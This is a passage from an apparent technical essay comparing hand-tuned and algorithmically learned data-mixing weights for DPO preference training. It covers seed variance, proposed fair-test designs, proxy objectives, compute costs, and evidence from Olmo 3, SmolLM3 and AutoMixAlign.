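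The value of 0.7 is an assumption, but it can be compared with measurements from Oh and colleagues. They trained 54 combinations of task, judge, model and selection method with online DPO, using three seeds each, and measured the change in average accuracy on seven benchmarks. In 44 combinations, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.61 points, with a pooled value of 0.62. In the other ten it ranged from 4.68 to 18.90, probably because some runs collapsed and others didn't. The assumed 0.7 is therefore reasonable for a broad average in a stable setup, but far too low for an unstable setup. Win rates were noisier, with a median standard deviation of 2.7 points.

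*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) is closer to a mixing experiment. It tested five ways of post-training three models at eleven mixture proportions, with three seeds each, and measured the models' agreement with Democratic views. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, or 1.2 to 7.6 percentage points if the score runs from 0 to 1. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. Scores on a single measure like this one should vary more than an average over many benchmarks.

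Researchers also have to check that changing the seed changes the run. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO on school mathematics problems with five seeds each. The researchers later found that a fault in the data sampler had made training identical for every seed. After fixing it, they repeated part of the work with five algorithms and found standard deviations of up to 2.01 points on 3-billion-parameter models. This figure is uncertain because they had only one or two seeds per algorithm at that size.

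In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) calculates that detecting a 5-point gain in reinforcement learning takes 16 seeds, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 100. By the formula above, that implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The table shows how quickly the required number of seeds rises.

| Basis for the estimate | Standard deviation | Seeds per arm, 1-point difference | Seeds per arm, 2-point difference |
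|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, average accuracy, unstable setups excluded | 0.62 | 7 | 2 |
| Assumed value | 0.7 | 8 | 2 |
| Mathematics score, 3-billion-parameter models | 2.01 | 64 | 16 |
| Online DPO, median for win rates | 2.7 | 115 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, implied by Verma's figures | 5 | 393 | 99 |

The twos are too optimistic, because two runs give almost no information about the variation. Three or four would be safer.

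Scoring the same model several times doesn't show how much the results would vary if it were retrained. The Olmo 3 team measured the standard deviation of repeated evaluations over 14 models. It was 1.48 points for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 1.24 for AlpacaEval, but only 0.25 for MATH. If the errors are independent, the average used in the mixing trials has an evaluation noise of about 0.25 points. HumanEval+ varied by 0.46, so evaluation noise can't explain the 17-point fall in its score when the team added code prompts, but chance variation in training could.

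*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) separated these two kinds of noise by training one recipe repeatedly with different seeds and scoring every model without random sampling. Variation from training was about twice the error bar people usually quote, which covers only the choice of test questions.

With one run per arm and a standard deviation of 0.7, a difference has to exceed about 1.9 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. AutoMixAlign's best gain over the better fixed rule would exceed that threshold in two of its three setups. But its averages cover only three to five benchmarks, so their standard deviation may be higher than 0.7.

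### A fair test

A fair test would give every method the same pool of preference pairs, number of training pairs and starting model, and would use the ordinary DPO loss throughout. A separate comparison could use AutoMixAlign's clipped loss for every method. The compute budget should cover everything needed to produce one final model, including specialist models, proxy runs and learning-rate trials.

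Suppose there are five sources and a budget of twenty runs on 100,000 pairs each. The rule of thumb from *Olmix* gives 18 proxy runs, so the budget would just cover full-size proxies. It could instead cover nine AutoMixAlign settings at two runs each.

| Arm | Runs to choose a recipe | Runs per final model | Runs for eight final models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tuner | 19 trials | 1 | 8 |
| Mixing law | 18 proxies and 1 check | 1 | 8 |
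| AutoMixAlign | 18, for nine settings | 2 | 16 |
| Fixed rules, including UniMax | 19, for rules and learning rates | 1 | 8 |

The human tuner would see the same development scores as the algorithms and could change the shares after each trial, but would have to stop after 19 trials. Each arm would then submit one recipe. The organisers would train each recipe with eight new seeds and score the models on benchmarks that nobody had used for tuning. Before seeing any results, they should choose the main comparison, the benchmark average and the smallest difference that matters. They should also count collapsed runs separately, because one collapse can move an eight-run average by several points.

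The whole test would take 115 training runs. At the earlier rough estimate of 30 processor-hours per run for an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 3,450 processor-hours, or about $6,900. Evaluation, longer answers and generating the pairs would add to this. Evaluation alone took 10 to 20 per cent of the compute used to develop Olmo 3's post-training recipe. The total cost would still be modest for a laboratory that trains its own models.

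With eight seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.7 points either way. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the margin would be about 2 points, and the organisers would need more seeds to detect a one-point difference.

Training with eight seeds measures how good one person's mix is, but gives little evidence of how well people tune mixes in general. Measuring that would require several people tuning independently, each with the same budget. It would also require more than one pool of data, since a person who does well with five familiar sources may do much worse with twenty unfamiliar ones.

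## Why hand-set weights are hard to beat

Nobody has run such a test on preference data, but theory, experiments on related questions and developers' own accounts give several reasons to expect a hand-tuned mix to do well in one. Some of these reasons have little to do with people being good at choosing weights.

### The best mix may have many near-equals

A smooth curve is almost level near its highest point. Suppose the benchmark average depends on one source's share $w$ as follows, where $w^*$ is the best share and $S^*$ is the score it gives:

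$$S(w) = S^* - c\,(w - w^*)^2$$

If a share that is 20 percentage points off costs 2 points of score, then $c$ is 0.005 and the other costs follow.

| Error in the share | Cost in score |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.13 |
| 10 points | 0.5 |
| 20 points | 2.0 |
| 35 points | 6.1 |

With the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.7 points assumed earlier, a comparison with one run per arm can detect a difference of about 1.9 points, which here corresponds to a share nearly 20 percentage points from the best one. Eight runs per arm would lower the detectable error only to about 12 percentage points. Even then, if an algorithm found the exact best share and a person's choice was 10 percentage points off, the comparison could not reliably detect the algorithm's advantage.

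Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company built its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, describes a similar result in pretraining. The team mixed two collections of web pages in ratios of 20/80, 40/60, 50/50, 60/40 and 80/20. The 50/50 and 60/40 mixes gave the best balance across benchmarks, and the team chose 50/50. Adding scientific papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange made no difference to the scores. With 25 per cent code, scores on English benchmarks fell significantly, and with 10 per cent the team saw no improvement over using none.

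*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* offers a possible explanation, based on a simplified model of pretraining. Sources often share skills, and changing the mix has less effect on how often a shared skill appears than on how often a skill found in only one source does. Suppose 30 per cent of chat examples and 20 per cent of code examples use the same skill. Moving from a 50/50 mix to 60/40 in favour of chat raises that skill's frequency from 25 to 26 per cent. A skill found in 20 per cent of code examples and no chat examples becomes a fifth less frequent, falling from 10 to 8 per cent.

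Large errors in the weights can hurt performance even when small ones barely matter. This could explain why the two fixed rules differed by 6 points in one of AutoMixAlign's tests. In the example above, a 6-point loss takes a weight error of about 35 points, and the fixed rules can easily be that far apart. In the earlier three-source example, switching from size-proportional to equal-share mixing cuts chat's share by 50 points. A few trials should be enough for a person to avoid errors of that size, and avoiding them achieves most of the available gain.

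The argument is weaker for small sources, where an error of a few points can be most of the share. In the same simplified model, part of each domain's loss falls as a power of the number of samples from it:

$$A_i\,(D h_i)^{-a_i}$$

Here $D$ is the total number of samples, $h_i$ is the domain's share, and $A_i$ and $a_i$ are constants. Suppose this were the whole loss, with $a_i = 0.3$ everywhere. If the best mix were 50/50, moving 5 points from one source to the other would raise the total loss by 0.2 per cent. If the best share of a safety source were 5 per cent, cutting it to 1 per cent would raise the total by 1.9 per cent, even though the change is only 4 points. So a developer can get chat's share somewhat wrong with little effect on the loss, but giving a small source only a fraction of its best share does more harm.

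A nearly level curve would also help explain a detail in AutoMixAlign's test on chat and code. Corrado and colleagues' plot for AMA-S, the version that changes the sampling, shows the source weights moving first towards chat, then back towards code, and ending close to equal with chat slightly ahead. AMA-S still scored 4.7 points more than equal-share mixing. The small difference in final weights is unlikely to explain that gain. The temporary shift towards chat and the clipped loss may each have helped.

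### A source's name doesn't say what its pairs teach

The name of a preference source usually describes its prompts, while DPO learns from the difference between the answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what a model would learn for a prompt $x$ if it could fit the data perfectly:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

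Here $\pi_w$ is how often an answer $y$ appears as the chosen answer, and $\pi_l$ is how often it appears as the rejected one. The derivation assumes that the two answers in a pair are drawn independently.

Suppose 60 per cent of the chosen answers in a code source use bulleted lists, compared with 50 per cent of the rejected ones, and the two sets differ in no other way. The reference model uses lists half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of a list by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the model would end up using lists 98 per cent of the time. Real training stops long before that point, but it still pushes the model toward lists without teaching it anything about code.

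The source weights don't appear in this formula because multiplying the loss on a prompt by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum. A model that could fit every prompt separately would therefore end up the same with any positive weights. In practice, weights matter because all the prompts share one set of parameters and training stops early. But changing the weight of a pair that teaches list-making won't make it teach programming.

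An experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows how strong the effect can be. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on answers with different numbers of bold section headings, then counted the headings in its replies to new prompts.

| Training | Headings per reply |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
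| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Nobody could have predicted from the prompts' origin alone whether a larger weight on this source would produce more or fewer headings.

The pairing also matters for general quality. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback and scored them with a reward model. They picked seven answers per prompt, at set points from the lowest score to the highest, and trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings, using the same prompts every time. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 34.6 per cent when the paired answers scored one and two standard deviations above the mean, and 48.2 per cent when they scored two above and two below. In the Olmo 3 trials, AlpacaEval scores ranged from 31.2 to 45.4 across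 mixes, so the choice of answers can matter about as much as removing whole domains, though the two experiments used different models.

Researchers disagree about which property of the answers matters most. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers consistently helped, while changing the rejected ones made little difference. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* finds that the chosen answers only have to be about as good as the starting model's own, and that beyond this the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers matters more. Xiao and colleagues' results give both views some support. On either view, how well training works depends on the answers rather than the prompt's domain.

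In *Olmo 3*, coding scores fell when the team added code prompts, and something similar may have happened with safety. A tenth of the prompts in the Instruct preference data concern safety, including 12,431 from WildJailbreak, a collection built around attempts to trick models into harmful answers. After preference training, the 32-billion-parameter model refused 51.5 per cent of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's test, down from 83.5 per cent before. It also answered 99.6 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 86.9 per cent. Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of the chosen answers, refuses only 25.7 per cent of the harmful prompts. If its answers to the safety prompts often complied, a larger share of safety prompts might have made the model less safe. The other nine-tenths of the mix may also have made the model more compliant, and the published scores don't show how much each part contributed.

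This problem affects both people and algorithms, so it mainly explains why better weights bring small gains. AutoMixAlign gives code more weight when its excess loss is high, even if more code pairs lower the coding scores. People have the advantage that they can stop when they see the scores fall, read the pairs and rebuild them, as the Olmo 3 team did when it made sure weaker models wrote some of the answers.

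Developers could also define sources by the method used to make the preference pairs. *DCRM* (2025) groups datasets by whether both answers in a pair came from the same model, and by whether a reward model or a fixed rule such as "prefer the larger model" picked the winner. Olmo 3's preference data contains two such groups, the Qwen pairs and the pairs ranked by a judge. Training on either group alone gave almost the same average score, and training on both gave a higher one. Learning weights for groups like these might help more than learning weights for chat and code, but this is a conjecture.

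### The algorithm optimises a stand-in

Developers want a model that people find useful, but no algorithm can measure usefulness directly. A algorithm that learns source weights has to optimise something measurable, such as excess loss or the loss on a validation set, and its weights are likely to do best on that measure. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) shows this in pretraining. One set of weights was chosen to minimise the predicted average loss over the training domains, and another to minimise the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a high-quality dataset meant to stand in for later tasks. Each set performed best on the target it was chosen for.

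Corrado and colleagues use loss as a stand-in for task performance because task losses tend to predict it, but their results show that the match is imperfect. AutoMixAlign tries to match each specialist's loss, treating the specialist's result as the best attainable. But with all three sources, the reweighting version, AMA-R, beat the best specialist on IFEval (48.4 to 43.4) and the code specialist on the programming test MBPP (54.3 to 52.2). A source's weight can therefore fall because the model has matched the specialist's loss, even though more training on that source might still raise the score. The earlier reward-model experiment also suggests that loss is an imperfect guide, since weights chosen to improve the final ranking helped three times as much as weights chosen to lower the preference loss.

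People who tune by hand examine both the benchmarks and the model's answers. To choose the final Instruct model after reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 team ranked the candidates by average score but broke ties using tests that don't reward long answers. The team also tried two limits on answer length during reinforcement learning. The scores hardly changed, but in an internal demo the team noticed undesirable behaviour from the 7-billion-parameter model with the longer limit and from the 32-billion-parameter model with the shorter one.

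Benchmarks are proxies too, and people can overfit them. A team that writes nine mixes after studying nine benchmark scores, then picks a winner on the same benchmarks, will also favour runs that scored well by chance. Reading the models' answers corrects for some of this but adds the readers' own tastes.

An algorithm can also optimize benchmark scores, as some Bayesian searches do. It then has the same target as a person setting weights by hand, but it has to train and evaluate a model for every mix it tries. Methods that use losses or gradients need less compute because they avoid this, so an algorithm tends to lose its compute advantage as its target gets closer to what the developer wants.

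### Full-scale trials are affordable

Automatic mixing comes from pretraining, where a full run takes too much compute to repeat twenty times. The main pretraining of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took 9.5 days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 processor-hours. A full set of learning-rate trials for DPO on the same model took about 18 hours, with 64 processors per run, so each run used at most 1,152 processor-hours. Pretraining therefore used as much compute as about 850 DPO runs.

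Pretraining teams therefore have to learn from trials much smaller than the final run, which can mislead them. Yuan and colleagues found that the importance of domains often shifts inconsistently as pretraining data grows. Hugging Face ran its main data trials on the full 3-billion-parameter model, because a very small model may be unable to learn many languages that a larger one handles easily. Each trial still covered at most 100 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the final 11 trillion. By contrast, Olmo 3's preference trials used 38 per cent as many pairs as the final 7-billion-parameter run.

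There are also fewer mixes to try. Three sources that each get at least 10 per cent can be combined in 36 ways in steps of 10 points, and twenty runs would cover more than half of them. If the curve is as flat as in the earlier example, the nearest mix on this grid would usually perform too much like the best one for the difference to be measurable.

Trial runs that take little compute also help algorithms, since a mixing law or a Bayesian search can use the same runs. But such runs remove the main reason to prefer an algorithm over hand-tuning, which is that it needs fewer trials.

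Hand tuning gets cruder when each trial takes more compute. In the reinforcement learning stage, the Olmo 3 team did not have the compute to test the full range of datasets. It trained on one dataset at a time for 500 to 1,000 steps, watched the scores, and then used roughly equal amounts of data from each domain, with slightly more mathematics and instruction following. The 32-billion-parameter model reused the mix from the 7-billion-parameter model. This mix was tested much less than Olmo 3's preference mix, so it would probably be easier for an algorithm to beat.

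### People bring limits that the score leaves out

Hugging Face included several kinds of data that did not improve its scores. It added small amounts of ten languages, including Chinese and Arabic, so that other developers could later adapt the model to them. It kept code at 10 per cent because it wanted a model that could program, whatever the effect on English benchmarks. It held mathematics to 3 per cent because it had only 54 billion tokens of it, and a larger share would have meant repeating them more than five times. An algorithm that minimised the average benchmark error would not account for these reasons.

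The nine benchmarks in Olmo 3's preference trials include no safety test. Removing the safety prompts lowered the average by 3.3 points, mostly because the score fell on HumanEval+, a programming test. An algorithm that maximised this average would have kept the safety data for its unexplained effect on code. If new code pairs had improved the programming score as much, the algorithm might have dropped the safety data.

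Developers can write many such limits into the optimisation. With invented numbers, a search might look like this:

$$\max_w \hat S(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{\text{WildChat}} \le 0.35,\;\; \hat R(w) \ge 90,\;\; \hat L(w) \le 400$$

Here $\hat S$ is the predicted benchmark average, $\hat R$ is the predicted safety score and $\hat L$ is the predicted average answer length in tokens. The cap on WildChat is easy to enforce because it limits a weight directly, like the repetition cap in *Olmix*. The other two limits each need a prediction fitted to trial runs. If the real safety score varies around its prediction with a standard deviation of 1 point, a mix predicted to score exactly 90 will fall below the floor half the time. The developer would need a predicted score of about 91.6 to reduce that to one time in twenty.

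This answers the objection for limits someone has already thought of. Limits on tone are harder to set in advance, because a person usually has to read a bad answer before knowing what to forbid. Once the Olmo 3 team had read enough of WildChat to settle on a cap, an algorithm could have applied it as easily as a person.

### What developers say about automatic mixing

Hugging Face tried two automatic methods in earlier pretraining projects. DoReMi shifts weight towards sources with high excess loss, and RHO-LOSS picks individual examples that the model has not yet learned but could. Both tended to settle on weights that roughly followed dataset sizes, and neither beat careful manual trials, so the company tuned SmolLM3's mix by hand.

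A plausible reason for this in DoReMi's case is that its comparison model trains on all the sources together. If it samples them in proportion to their size, a similar proxy trained on the same mix will reach about the same loss on every source. The excess losses will then be close to zero and provide little signal for changing the weights. AutoMixAlign avoids this by training a separate specialist model for each source.

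Hugging Face's account is useful because companies seldom publish methods that didn't work for them, but it leaves out the automatic mixes' scores and how much effort went into them. Hugging Face also wrote that the best recent models still relied on manual tuning.

Snowflake's *The Recipe for Success* describes why a team might turn to automation. The company wanted to add more datasets to its pretraining mix but found no simple formula for a good non-uniform one, so it ran many trials of DoReMi on models with 350 million parameters.

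The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is more critical of hand tuning. When it released Olmix, it wrote that many practitioners end up adjusting mixes manually, with little way to know whether they are losing performance. Ai2 was promoting its own tool, but the criticism is fair, because trying a few mixes shows which of them is best but not how much better an untried one would be. Ai2 itself used a learned method for Olmo 3's pretraining data, which had dozens of sources, but relied on expert intuition for the preference data.

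### Where learned weights should have the advantage

That division of labour suggests that an algorithm has an advantage when there are many sources. *LinMix* (2026) sets pretraining weights for a 200-billion-token collection split into 24 topics, and then into 288 combinations of topic and format. Removing the 288 combinations one at a time would take 288 runs and produce more results than a person could keep track of. With so many domains, some of the estimated effects are unreliable, so *LinMix* also tests dividing each estimate by its standard error, which favours domains whose benefit is more certain.

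In pretraining experiments, learned weights have beaten a fixed rule with as many as 64 domains. They would probably beat a hand-tuned mix there too, but this has not been tested, and for preference data it is a conjecture that they would. Olmo 3's Instruct preference data comes from 23 named datasets, which the team treated as a few broad domains. An algorithm could weight each dataset separately, but it would then need 72 runs by the rule of thumb from *Olmix*.

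Frequent changes to the data are another reason hand-set weights are hard to beat. Ai2 describes these changes as going on for months before a final run. Reusing old ratios has been shown to work in pretraining, but nobody has shown that it beats a person adjusting last month's mix by hand, on preference data or elsewhere. People also reuse old mixes, and they may be slower to notice when one has stopped working.

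A strong conflict between sources should help an algorithm because the score then falls faster as the weights move away from their best values. If a 20-point error in the weights lowers the score by 8 points instead of 2, a 5-point error lowers it by half a point, and precise weights start to matter. This condition has the most direct evidence from DPO. AutoMixAlign gained far more over the fixed rules on chat and code, where both rules had harmed the model's programming, than on chat and safety, although clipping the loss probably accounts for part of the gain. An advantage over hand-tuned weights is still conjecture, because a person who saw the programming scores fall would have changed the mix.

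The last condition is a shortage of expert time. The Olmo 3 team's candidate mixes drew on ten earlier trials and long familiarity with the data, which a small team or a newcomer won't have. AutoMixAlign needs about two training runs and a few settings. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* found that models of different sizes in the same family responded similarly to changes in the weights, and suggests fitting the weights on a small model and using them on a larger one. No study appears to have measured how many hours people spend on a preference mix or how well they do with fewer, so this advantage is also a conjecture. It may be the most practical one, since a team with nobody to tune the mix would otherwise probably use a fixed rule, and the automatic methods have already beaten fixed rules.
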